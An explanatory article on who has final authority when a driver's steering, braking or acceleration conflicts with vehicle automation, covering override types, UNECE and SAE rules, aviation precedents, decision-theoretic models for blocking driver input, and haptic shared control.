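# Who has the final say over steering and braking: immediate, delayed and mediated override in automated driving

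## Steering, braking and the three forms of override

Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, some only for a moment in an emergency and some for hours on a motorway. Most of these cars also have a person in the driving seat, whose steering wheel and pedals act on the same tyres. Sooner or later the two sets of commands conflict. For example, the driver turns left while the software steers straight on, or presses the accelerator while the software brakes. The car cannot do both, so its designers have to decide in advance which input takes effect. Final authority is the power to decide which input takes effect. An override is a human input that takes priority over the automation's steering, braking or acceleration, whether or not the automation stays switched on.

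Conflicts of this kind will probably become more common. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a notice from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that new standards were endorsed in January 2026 at UNECE, the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules apply in Europe and many other countries. The standards let a driver assistance system overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on everywhere else. The car may then start to pull out before the driver has thought of overtaking.

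### From the driver's hands and feet to the tyres

In most cars a solid column still joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, a 2017 US government paper by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement, electric power steering. A motor on the column or the steering rack adds its torque to the driver's, and the combined torque is transmitted mechanically to the wheels. The motor usually just makes steering easier, but lane-centring software can also command it. In some designs, the motor can also resist the driver's hands at high speed to make the car steadier, and correct for a crosswind without driver input. Because the column never disconnects, the driver feels all this through the steering wheel and can push back. To let the driver override the motor, a designer only has to limit its torque to a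 level the driver can resist by hand.

Steer-by-wire removes the steering column or keeps it only as a backup. Sensors measure how far and how hard the driver turns the wheel, a computer sends a signal, and a motor at the front axle does all the steering. A second motor produces an artificial steering feel. According to Autocar's *Driven*, Tesla and Toyota dropped the mechanical link before Mercedes-Benz, which now offers the technology on its EQS saloon in every market where the car is sold. Autorevue's *Steer-by-Wire* (2026) notes that the EQS steering wheel turns 170 degrees from lock to lock. Mercedes-Benz's *Pioneering spirit reloaded* (2026) adds that the ratio between the movement of the steering wheel and that of the road wheels changes with the situation, and that the software calculates the feel of the road and leaves out unwanted vibration. The system has two signal paths, and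 if both fail, the rear axle and the brakes on individual wheels can still turn the car. In BYD's Fang Cheng Bao Tai 9, the steering wheel folds into the dashboard in ten seconds, according to Kardoudi's *BYD just killed the steering wheel as we know it* (2026).

A steering column lets a driver physically overpower the automation, whatever the software does. In pure steer-by-wire, the driver's hands only send a request, and the software determines how much authority the driver has. The software also generates the feel at the rim, by which a driver would notice a conflict with the automation. Becker and colleagues list false feedback that leads a driver to steer wrongly as a hazard specific to steer-by-wire.

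The brake pedal pushes a piston that raises the pressure in the brake fluid, which presses the pads against the discs. A booster multiplies the force of the driver's foot. Older boosters use engine vacuum. Newer electric cars often have an electric booster, which helps keep the pedal feel steady while the car switches between friction braking and energy recovery, as the trade site 42how explains. Software controls a modulator, a block of valves with a pump, between the piston and the wheels. It can use the valves to release pressure that the driver has built up, and the pump to build pressure when the driver isn't pressing the pedal. Anti-lock braking uses the valves to stop a wheel from locking, since a locked wheel grips less and no longer steers. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when the car departs from the path the driver is steering, and can also cut engine power.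 Requests from cruise control or emergency braking go to the same control unit, which arbitrates between them and the driver's own braking.

Because of this layout, a driver can add to the automation's braking by pressing the brake pedal, but no pedal directly reduces it. To stop the automation from braking, the driver has to signal some other way, usually with the accelerator, and the software has to be written to treat that signal as a cancellation.

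### Immediate, delayed and mediated override

In an immediate override, the human input takes full effect as soon as it passes a set threshold. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a chosen speed and a gap to the car ahead, but if the driver presses the accelerator to pass a lorry on a motorway, the car speeds up at once.

The threshold is meant to filter out accidental inputs, such as a knee against the wheel. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its motorway lane at up to 130 km/h while the driver may be using the car's own screen. Steering overrides such a system once it exceeds a specified force for a specified duration, both of which depend on whether the driver appears attentive, judged for instance by gaze. Braking overrides the system when the driver's input would slow the car more than the system already is.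 An "immediate" override can therefore take a moment to register, and a light touch on the brake during hard automatic braking has no effect.

A delayed override takes full effect only after some condition is met. Suppose a car cuts in sharply, the lane keeping system brakes hard, and the startled driver hits the off switch. UNECE allows the system to stay on until the risk of imminent collision has passed, where an imminent risk is one that braking below 5 m/s² could not avert. The switch itself adds a smaller delay because it needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a long press or a double press.

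In a mediated override, the automation stands between the human input and the vehicle, and scales, checks or reinterprets that input. Anti-lock brakes are a familiar example. When the driver demands full brake pressure, the system applies less at the wheel to help the driver stop. Mediation can also work against the driver's aim. If a driver steers towards the next lane without noticing a car alongside, the steering wheel may have little effect, because UNECE lets the lane keeping system reduce or suppress any driver input that it has linked to an imminent collision. Suppression is the most extreme form of mediation, in which the input has no effect at all.

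All three examples of override proper can occur in one car on one trip, and the same regulation permits all three for a single system. The forms therefore describe what happens to a particular input at a particular moment. For example, a car may give up control immediately when the driver steers, but not when the driver presses the off switch.

### Override, deactivation and momentary intervention

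Deactivation means switching the automation off, which leaves the human with the whole driving task. The driver who accelerated past the lorry did not deactivate the cruise control, so the car goes back to its set speed when the driver releases the pedal. UNECE likewise defines an override as an input that has priority "while the system is still active". UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the counterpart for driver assistance, refers to action to "temporarily intervene". It also distinguishes a system that is off from one on stand-by, which is switched on but produces no control output.

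Lu and de Winter instead sort changes of control into four types, based on who starts the change and who has control afterwards. For example, a driver who presses the off switch starts a change that ends with the driver in control. Pressing the accelerator for a few seconds, after which cruise control resumes, fits this scheme less easily because the change is so brief.

Overriding the system often deactivates it too. In a car with automated lane keeping, this happens when the driver steers while holding the wheel and the system does not suppress the input. The regulation's introduction states that the driver can "override" the system at any time, which seems inconsistent with the clause on suppression. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate", according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

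The difference between override and deactivation matters most in the seconds afterwards. The automation resumes after an override, but after deactivation nobody steers unless the driver does, and a driver who caused it by accident may not realise. UNECE therefore requires the car to indicate every deactivation. It also forbids an automatic switch to a lesser function that would keep steering or controlling speed, since that could leave the driver unsure who is doing what. Emergency braking and stability control must stay available, however, so the car can still brake against the wishes of a driver who has just taken back the whole task.

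Emergency functions belong to a different category from continuous automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts continuous automation into levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the automation handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and the driver still watches the road and stays responsible. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3 a person must take over on request, at Level 4 the system can bring itself to safety within set conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a human could.

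SAE excludes automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, from this scale, along with stability control and lane keeping assistance, because these systems intervene only momentarily and do not change the driver's role. Even at Level 0, therefore, a car can brake against the driver's intention. This reverses the usual pattern in continuous automation, where the human interrupts a machine that is already driving.

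### What a faster reaction is worth

The case for letting a machine prevail rests heavily on speed, and a simple calculation shows how much speed can buy. Stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes act plus the distance covered while braking:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Take a car at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, and braking at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. The braking itself takes about 48 m whoever starts it. A machine that reacts in 0.3 s adds 8 m and stops in about 57 m. A person who reacts in 1.5 s adds 42 m and stops in about 90 m.

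The difference is greater than the 33 m between them suggests. Where the first car stops, the second has braked for only 15 m and is still doing about 83 km/h, with more than two thirds of its original kinetic energy. To stop in the same 57 m, the person would have had to be driving at 73 km/h.

Both reaction times are illustrative, but UNECE uses similar margins. Its test for a car that cuts in ahead assumes braking at 6 m/s² and allows the automation a further 0.35 s. When a lane keeping system changes lanes, a vehicle approaching from behind gets up to 1.4 s before it should have to brake. UNECE does not call either figure a reaction time in the regulation. The US brake standard excludes reaction time because, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, stopping distance is measured from the moment force reaches the brake control.

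For a driver who has let the automation drive, 1.5 s is an optimistic reaction time. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, reviewed studies of drivers taking back control and found that they respond much as they do in a manual emergency, only later. They have to look back at the road, return their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, understand the scene and choose what to do. Any of these steps can be the slowest; someone who is eating may know what to do before they have a hand free. When a lane keeping system asks its driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre. A car at 100 km/h travels 278 m in ten seconds.

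### Two hard cases

The calculation assumes that braking is the right response. When it is, an immediate override can lose the machine's advantage if the human reacts late or presses the wrong pedal. For steering systems, Becker and colleagues count it as a hazard when a driver's command overrides an active safety function and leaves the car with more or less steering than safety requires.

The list also includes the reverse, a car that turns less than its driver has commanded. This is the second hard case, in which the driver acts deliberately for a reason the machine cannot detect. A driver may accelerate because a lorry is approaching fast from behind, or swerve around something the camera has missed. UNECE concedes that driver assistance may fail to recognise some conditions and relies on the driver to compensate. In this case the machine's speed does harm. If it brakes at 8 m/s² for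 no good reason and the driver needs 1.5 s to respond, a car travelling at 100 km/h slows to 57 km/h, with traffic behind, before the driver reacts. The doctrine that a human should always have the final say gives the right answer here but the wrong one in the first case.

Asking whether the human acted deliberately doesn't help much either. *Automation*, by the legal scholar Smith, puts two events on a single slide about authority, next to SAE's provision that an automated driving system may delay a disengagement its user has requested. In the first, the attack on a Berlin Christmas market, automatic brakes stopped the attacker's truck. In the second, Ethiopian pilots struggled against the flight controls of their Boeing 737 MAX. The attacker and the pilots all acted deliberately, but the automatic brakes were rightly able to override the attacker.

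When a driver presses the accelerator during automatic braking, the sensors register the foot's position and force, but these readings can be the same whether the driver has panicked or has seen the lorry. A check on the driver's gaze, like the one in UNECE's steering threshold, adds a little evidence, since a person who is looking at the road is more likely to mean what they do.

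## Theory: should the human always have the final say?

### The doctrine of human-centred automation

Many aviation engineers, who faced this problem decades before carmakers did, adopted human-centred automation, the doctrine that machines should assist a human operator who remains in command. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, takes the doctrine's usual wording from Woods (1989) and Billings (1997): "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation".

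The argument for the rule begins with responsibility. Billings (1991) points out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* that a captain is responsible for the safety of the flight, and that US regulations give captains almost unlimited authority for that reason. It would make little sense to hold someone responsible for an outcome while denying them the means to change it.

Billings also argues that people must be able to step in because they can do things machines can't. Weather is hard to predict, and aircraft break in ways that no designer foresaw, as in the catastrophic engine failure of a DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. People can pick out a faint signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw on analogies when they lack direct experience. Computers also fail, and Billings expected flight-critical ones to fail in unpredicted ways.

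Billings thought pilots could make mistakes, and wanted automation to monitor them and perhaps question dangerous actions. But letting it forbid those actions would reduce the pilot's authority.

These arguments do not all apply equally well to cars. The argument from responsibility depends on who is responsible, which the law could change. The arguments from human knowledge and machine error hold only where the person knows more than the machine or has time to correct it, and drivers often lack the time. Inagaki compares how much warning pilots and drivers get. An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its advice 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within five seconds. A ground-proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead. A driver may get only a few seconds and has far less training than a pilot.

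### Inagaki and Sheridan's reply

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that the human should have the final say in some contexts but not in others. They defend what they call machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the automation temporarily takes control without being asked.

Two cases show different kinds of driver error. In the braking case, the car ahead slows sharply and a distracted driver does nothing. In the lane-change case, the driver starts to steer into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, describes the first error as omission-like and the second as commission-like.

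In the model, U means that the traffic situation is actually unsafe, and S that it is actually safe. A means that the driver is acting (braking or starting to change lanes), and NA that the driver isn't. Quotation marks indicate the computer's classification, which may be wrong. For example, P("U" | S) is the probability that the computer classifies a safe situation as unsafe.

In the braking case, the computer checks the traffic first. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either warns the driver or applies the brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently, so the probabilities multiply. With a warning:

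P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver brakes | warning)

With automatic braking, the last factor disappears:

P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of failures to brake, and that 70% of drivers brake in time after a warning. The warning would then prevent about 66% of the accidents, and automatic braking would prevent about 94%.

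The computer also makes mistakes. It may fail to detect that the driver is already braking, with probability P("U" | U) × P("NA" | A). This should be rare, because a car can easily sense its own brake pedal. If it did happen, the driver would merely feel stronger braking than expected. False alarms matter more. When the road is safe and the driver rightly isn't braking, the computer intervenes with probability P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA). This probability is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but a needless warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while needless braking may get the car hit from behind.

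Waiting to collect more data can reduce false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan note that waiting also makes a warning less effective, because the driver has less time to respond. It reduces the effectiveness of automatic brakes much less, since they can wait until almost the last moment at which braking still works.

For the lane change, the computer checks the driver first, perhaps inferring the intention from glances at the side mirror, and then the traffic. Besides warning the driver, it can apply soft protection, which the driver can overpower. An example is a steering wheel that becomes stiffer. It can also apply hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while and allows no override. The formula has the same shape as before:

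P(accident prevented | A, U) = P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(driver breaks off | warning or soft protection)

Hard protection removes the last factor, because the driver's decision no longer matters. The table applies the model to made-up figures. The computer detects 90% of lane changes and 95% of unsafe gaps, and misclassifies 2% of safe gaps as unsafe. Of drivers making a mistake, 60% heed a warning and 80% give way to a stiffer wheel.

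| Response | Dangerous lane changes prevented | Safe lane changes opposed | Options for a driver who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 51% | 1.8% | Ignore it |
| Soft protection | 68% | 1.8% | Steer harder |
| Hard protection | 86% | 1.8% | Wait |

The computer may also wrongly infer that a driver wants to change lanes. Stiffening the wheel without an alert then does little harm, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't feel it, whereas they would hear a needless warning.

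Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machine-initiated trading of authority is effective and indispensable for avoiding accidents in both cases. Part of this result follows from the algebra alone. Removing a factor that can't exceed 1 can't lower a product, so acting always prevents at least as many accidents as warning. Inagaki and Sheridan also count every correctly triggered intervention as a success. Their assumption that errors are independent could fail, for instance if low sun blinded both the road camera and the driver camera.

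A bigger gap is that the equations have no term for the harm done by a wrongful intervention or for how often real emergencies occur. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss the harm in words. They suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that forbids what they want to do. They propose soft protection as a compromise because it lets the driver take back authority.

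### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

The same choice arose earlier in fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers process the pilot's inputs before they reach the control surfaces. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire largely with the A320 in 1988, according to its *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023). In normal mode, these Airbus aircraft don't let pilots exceed set limits on speed, pitch, bank, structural load and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The wing stalls if this angle is too large.

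Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes the company's principle that "The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane". Airways Magazine's *Airbus flight laws* explains that the pilot feels resistance and gets visual and audible alerts as the aircraft nears a limit, but can exceed the limit in an emergency.

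Many pilots objected to hard limits. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the Air Line Pilots Association, argues that such limits may only replace pilot error with design error, because no designer can foresee every situation. Rogers's example is an A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993 and skimmed over the water. The software unlocked reverse thrust only when it registered enough weight on both main wheels. At first there was too little weight, so the crew couldn't slow the aircraft in time to stop on the remaining runway.

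Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics bubble of protection* (1999) reports another objection, that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to pull more than the permitted 2.5 g, since overloading the airframe is less bad than the impact. Its example is a China Airlines 747 whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g after it went out of control in 1985. According to Inagaki, an engine had failed, the autopilot was masking the effect, and the aircraft rolled over and dived when the captain disconnected it. The case therefore also partly supports hard limits, because a limit on bank might have prevented the dive that made the pull necessary.

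Airbus replies that loss-of-control accidents are down 89% for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. But Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 as having such protection, so the figure supports protection in general but doesn't show whether it should be hard or soft. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many other ways. Billings had warned that real emergencies are so rare that evidence for either philosophy would be difficult to get.

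Even Rogers accepts that pilots needn't be able to break the aircraft, and wants a simple, intuitive way to disengage the protection up to the structural or aerodynamic limit. Inagaki, arguing from the other side, points to combinations of inputs that nobody could want. Near Cali in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded to a ground-proximity warning by applying full thrust and pulling up hard, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Automatic retraction would have served the pilots' latest intention.

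Inagaki adds that operators could approve such life-saving actions in advance. This would suit a ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft that first warns the pilot to pull up. The system doesn't intervene if the pilot responds vigorously, and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. The case for advance approval is weaker in a car, however. Billings insisted that consent to automation must be informed, and someone who borrows or rents a car may not know that it can block the driver's steering.

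Another reason for caution in applying arguments about aircraft to cars is that an aircraft's limits mostly concern its own motion and structure, while the danger of a lane change depends on other vehicles, which the car's sensors may miss. Mistaken interventions can be deadly in aircraft too. According to Mumaw, the crews in the two 737 MAX accidents couldn't overcome the effects of an automatic flight-control function.

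### When blocking an input does less harm than obeying it

A rule for choosing has to combine the chance that the human is wrong with the cost of each kind of error. Take a conflict in which the automation has classified a human input as dangerous. Call the probability that the input really is mistaken, given the conflict, p. Let L(obey) be the extra loss from obeying a mistaken input instead of blocking it, and L(block) the extra loss from blocking a right one instead of obeying it. Obeying has an expected loss of p × L(obey), and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L(block). The automation should therefore suppress the input only when

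p × L(obey) > (1 − p) × L(block)

which is the same as p > L(block) / (L(obey) + L(block)). If both errors are equally bad, the human has to be wrong in more than half of all conflicts before suppression pays. If obeying a mistaken input is a hundred times worse, about one conflict in a hundred is enough.

This is ordinary decision theory, and Inagaki and Sheridan's probabilities supply most of what it needs. For lane changes, let r be the share that drivers begin into an unsafe gap. Bayes' theorem then gives

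p = r × P("U" | U) / [r × P("U" | U) + (1 − r) × P("U" | S)]

The chance of detecting the lane change cancels out. In the table below, which is again illustrative, the computer recognises 95% of unsafe gaps and L(obey) is 100 units.

| Situation | Unsafe lane changes (r) | False alarms in safe gaps | L(block) | p | Expected loss: obey | Expected loss: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lane change | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 8.7% | 8.7 | 0.9 |
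| Blocking is itself dangerous | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 8.7% | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Mistakes are rarer | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 | 0.09% | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Mistakes are rarer, sensors better | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 8.7% | 8.7 | 0.9 |

In 100,000 ordinary lane changes, drivers make 100 mistakes and the computer catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms, so when it objects to a lane change, the driver is right more than nine times out of ten. Blocking the lane change is still the better policy, because wrongly keeping a driver in lane does very little harm. The driver might miss an exit.

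That changes when staying in lane is dangerous. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) describes a driver who swerves to avoid hitting the car ahead and closes in on another car in the next lane. Automation that blocked the swerve could prevent the sideways collision but cause the rear-end one. If L(block) is 20 units, obeying the driver becomes the better policy, even though the sensors are no worse than before.

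Blocking the driver can also become the worse choice when the mistake is rare. If drivers make it only once in 100,000 lane changes, nearly every conflict is a false alarm, and blocking does about ten times as much harm as obeying. Engineers would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold to restore the original balance. A high detection rate is therefore a poor argument for blocking unless it comes with a false-alarm rate and an estimate of how often drivers err. A system that helps careless drivers may also do careful ones more harm than good, because a larger share of its interventions against them will be wrong.

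Soft protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver push through, is a third option. Its value depends on whether drivers who are right push through more often than drivers who are wrong. Suppose 80% of mistaken drivers give way to a stiffer wheel, but only 30% of drivers who are right do. In the ordinary lane change, soft protection then has an expected loss of 2.0 units, worse than hard protection at 0.9 but much better than obeying the driver at 8.7. Where blocking is dangerous, its expected loss is 7.2, lower than either alternative. The extra force is further evidence of what the driver wants, but it shows determination, which a panicking driver or an attacker may also have.

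The condition also helps explain why automatic braking is easier to defend than blocking a lane change. Automatic braking contradicts very little when the driver has done nothing, because the driver has given no sign of a decision. But a driver who turns the wheel has usually looked and chosen to do so, which should lower the estimate of p.

On a public road, much of L(obey) falls on other people, who haven't agreed to bear it. This weakens the objection that the arithmetic leaves out a driver's right to make mistakes. A harder problem is that a designer must set the values years before the conflict, as averages over many drivers and roads. Billings similarly argued that hard limits in aircraft put the designer, rather than the pilot, in ultimate command.

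Who should have the final say may even change within seconds. Inagaki analysed an engine failure during take-off, when the pilot must stop or continue. Above a speed called V1, the rule is to continue. Inagaki showed mathematically that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot may hesitate because they are unsure whether the engine has failed. Between those two points, the answer depends on the situation.

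### When responsibility and authority come apart

Billings's first argument was that responsible people need authority. Flemisch and colleagues, whose 2012 framework Muslim and Itoh draw on, extend it to four concepts. Ability is having the means to do something, including the skill and time. Authority is what an actor may do. Control is the actual influence on events. Responsibility is a duty to act correctly, for which others may later hold the actor to account. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. When a parent and a young child cross a busy road hand in hand, the parent is better able to judge the traffic, decides when to cross and takes the blame if something goes wrong.

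The framework also separates the authority to control from the authority to change who is in control. For example, a car may have the authority to steer once the driver has switched the function on, but not the authority to take over the steering on its own.

Hard protection can create a mismatch between a driver's ability, authority and responsibility. If a driver steers around a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed and the car suppresses the steering, the driver has the ability to prevent the accident but not the authority. If the law still holds the driver responsible, it punishes the party that acted correctly, and the company that set the threshold for suppressing the steering has less reason to improve it. Drivers may also become less careful if they expect the car to catch their errors. Billings similarly asked whether protection from control errors would make pilots less mindful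 of safe limits.

Yet giving the human the final say doesn't ensure that ability matches authority and responsibility. A driver with half a second to react in an emergency has the authority and responsibility to act but not the ability. Inagaki and Sheridan use this point to argue against always giving the human the final say. They argue that it may be unwise to blame people for accidents they had no time to prevent just because they held all the authority.

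Flemisch and colleagues encountered the problem in HAVEit, an EU project on highly automated vehicles. Their design let the automation take over when the driver couldn't react in time, but the driver could still override it. This was inconsistent by their own standard, because the driver then had more authority than ability. They accepted it because the law required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

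A more consistent arrangement would shift responsibility together with authority, so that the manufacturer answers for what happens while its software suppresses the driver's input. The practical objection is that nobody can divide responsibility so precisely in advance. Flemisch and colleagues concede that responsibility can seldom be given as an exact number before an accident, though courts often assign percentages afterwards. They still want designers to settle the rough division before the car goes on sale.

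A mismatch can also arise from false beliefs about who is in control, as when a driver switches the automation off by accident and nobody steers. Flemisch and colleagues consider this more dangerous than the opposite error, where both act at once. They propose that the automation withdraw only after clear signs that the driver has taken over, such as hands on the wheel and force on the wheel or a pedal.

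Acting immediately can still be fatal. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally commanded a go-around, an aborted landing followed by a climb, and then tried to land anyway. Inagaki describes how the computer countered the pilot's inputs as if they were a disturbance. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft eventually stalled and crashed. Neither the pilot nor the computer had clear priority, so their combined inputs produced a result that neither the pilot nor the designers wanted.

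### How control should pass in a critical moment

Muslim and Itoh use the term "authority threshold" for the point beyond which the driver can hardly regain control. Some designs never cross it, because the driver can always override the automation, while others cross it in a single step. Muslim and Itoh want to avoid such an abrupt jump from human to machine authority, so they prefer an intermediate stage in which the driver and the automation both contribute and the automation's share grows as the risk rises.

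In this scheme, the automation compares the driver's performance with what the situation demands. If the driver falls short, it first applies a guiding force to the wheel or pedals, and the strength of that force depends on how much the driver cooperates. If that fails, it takes over only the part of driving that needs correction, for example the steering, while the driver keeps control of the speed. Control later returns to the driver gradually. The threshold for intervening depends largely on the time left before a collision. The automation must also consider every nearby hazard, since avoiding one may lead to another.

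Muslim and Itoh suggest that even hard protection may be compatible with human-centred automation, because the driver still controls the speed and so cooperates in the manoeuvre. This stretches the doctrine a long way, since a driver who can only slow down while the car blocks their steering doesn't have the final say over steering. Their gradual approach also needs enough time for an intermediate stage. If a collision is half a second away, the designer must still choose between hard protection and none. Muslim and Itoh leave the exact threshold to later research, and acknowledge that no experiment has yet validated their proposals.

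A sudden takeover may startle the driver, who then fights it or loses trust in the car. To address this, Inagaki and colleagues added a level 6.5 to Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto an action, and at level 7, the computer acts and informs the human afterwards. At level 6.5, the computer tells the human what it is about to do and then acts immediately. The warning reduces surprise without delaying the action. Muslim and Itoh point out that such scales don't determine who has final authority, since a car may brake without permission and still let the driver cancel the braking.

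Regulators have raised a different objection, that drivers who know the car will save them may stop paying attention. Japan's authorities were cautious for this reason, and Inagaki reported in 2011 that emergency braking there was used only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid it. Inagaki doubts that the objection applies to emergency functions, because drivers rarely see them work and so have little basis for trusting them. The functions also act for only a few seconds, so a driver who relied on them would risk their life to gain too little time to do anything useful.

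Muslim and Itoh are less confident, and note that merely having assistance seems to encourage people to take more risks and check their surroundings less. Inagaki's argument deals with the seconds of the intervention, but a driver could become less watchful over a whole journey. It also offers little reassurance about cruise control and lane keeping, which people use for long stretches and which do free their attention for other things.

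## Control models: how human and machine inputs are combined

An arbitration scheme is the rule that combines the driver's and the automation's commands into one. It determines practical details that the theory leaves open, such as how hard a driver must push to override soft protection.

### A switch with a threshold

The simplest scheme is a switch that turns off the automation's input when the driver applies enough force. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated*, built one for a driving simulator. As soon as the driver's torque on the wheel exceeds 0.2 N·m, the automation's torque drops to zero and the driver steers alone. Once the driver's torque has stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation's torque gradually builds up again.

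On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm, 0.2 N·m is a push of about 1 N at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. Anyone can push that hard in an emergency, but drivers can also do it without meaning to. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports average torques of 0.8 to 0.9 N·m from drivers taking over in a gentle bend at 36 km/h. Steering systems differ, but with such a low threshold, a driver who only helps the wheel round a bend could trigger an override. Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) describe triggering one when they nudged the wheel to show that they were paying attention.

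A higher threshold or a minimum duration filters out such accidental inputs, but it also delays deliberate overrides. If the system requires half a second of steady force, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 m before the override takes effect.

The rule for switching back matters too. If a driver steers around a motorcyclist the sensors missed, then relaxes for a second, the switch returns the steering to software that still hasn't detected the motorcyclist.

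A car can also reduce the automation's input gradually instead of cutting it off at once. In one version that Lv and colleagues tested, the automation's torque fell by 2.5 N·m per second after the driver intervened, so a torque of 1 N·m would reach zero in 0.4 s.

### Two springs on one wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel at the same time, and the driver feels what the motor is doing. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms as a spring and a damper that pull the wheel towards the angle the driver intends. Their motor behaves like a second spring and damper, which pull towards the automation's target angle. If the steering column is rigid, the torques on the wheel balance as follows:

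J·θ″ = K_H(θ_H − θ) + B_H(θ_H′ − θ′) + K_A(θ_A − θ) + B_A(θ_A′ − θ′) + τ_road

Here θ is the actual angle of the wheel, and θ_H and θ_A are the angles that the human and the automation are steering for. K is stiffness, the torque per radian of disagreement. B is damping, J is the inertia of all the moving parts including the driver's arms, and τ_road is the torque from the tyres. One prime marks a speed and two an acceleration. When nothing is moving and the road torque is negligible, the equation reduces to

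θ = (K_H·θ_H + K_A·θ_A) / (K_H + K_A)

In this model, the wheel settles at an average of the driver's and the automation's intended angles, weighted by stiffness, so the stiffer of the two has more authority. Drivers raise their stiffness by gripping harder, using both hands or tensing opposing muscles, while the automation's stiffness is set in software. If the driver lets go, the driver's stiffness, K_H, falls to zero and the wheel moves to the automation's angle. In a real car it may stop short of that angle, because the tyres pull the wheel back towards the centre.

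An average is a sensible compromise between 10° and 14° to the left. It is a terrible one when there is an obstacle in the middle of the lane and the two sides have chosen different ways round it. Suppose the driver steers 30° left (+30°), the automation steers 30° right (−30°), and both have a stiffness of 1 N·m/rad:

θ = (1 × 30° + 1 × (−30°)) / (1 + 1) = 0°

The car drives straight at the obstacle, although either swerve alone would have missed it. The table shows what other stiffnesses would do.

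| Driver's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Automation's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Wheel angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 3 | 1 | 15° left |
| 1 | 0.1 | 25° left |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20° right |

Izadi and Ghasemi found the same deadlock in simulation. Their driver steered toward 1 radian in one direction and the automation toward 0.9 radians in the other, with equal stiffness, and the wheel stayed close to zero.

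A real driver who felt the wheel resist would probably try to turn it further. In the example, the driver would have to aim for 90° left to get 30°. That is physically possible, but the driver must first notice the resistance and respond, and in an emergency there may be no time.

### Shifting stiffness during a conflict

The software can break the deadlock by changing the automation's stiffness during the conflict. An early scheme, *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015), uses the driver's torque, the automation's torque and the car's sideways speed to estimate which of the two is leading and whether their inputs agree. If they don't, it weakens the assistance. It can also switch to following a different lane when the driver starts to change lanes.

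Izadi and Ghasemi's controller can favour either the driver or the automation. It predicts a tenth of a second ahead and chooses the stiffness and damping that minimise a weighted sum of three quantities: the wheel's distance from the driver's intended angle, its distance from the automation's angle, and the torque between the two sides. To favour the driver, the controller uses weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8. Because the automation's angle then has no weight, the controller lowers the stiffness to reduce the torque between the two sides, as in the third row of the table. To favour the automation, it uses weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.2 and raises the stiffness until the wheel moves towards the automation's angle, as in the fourth row.

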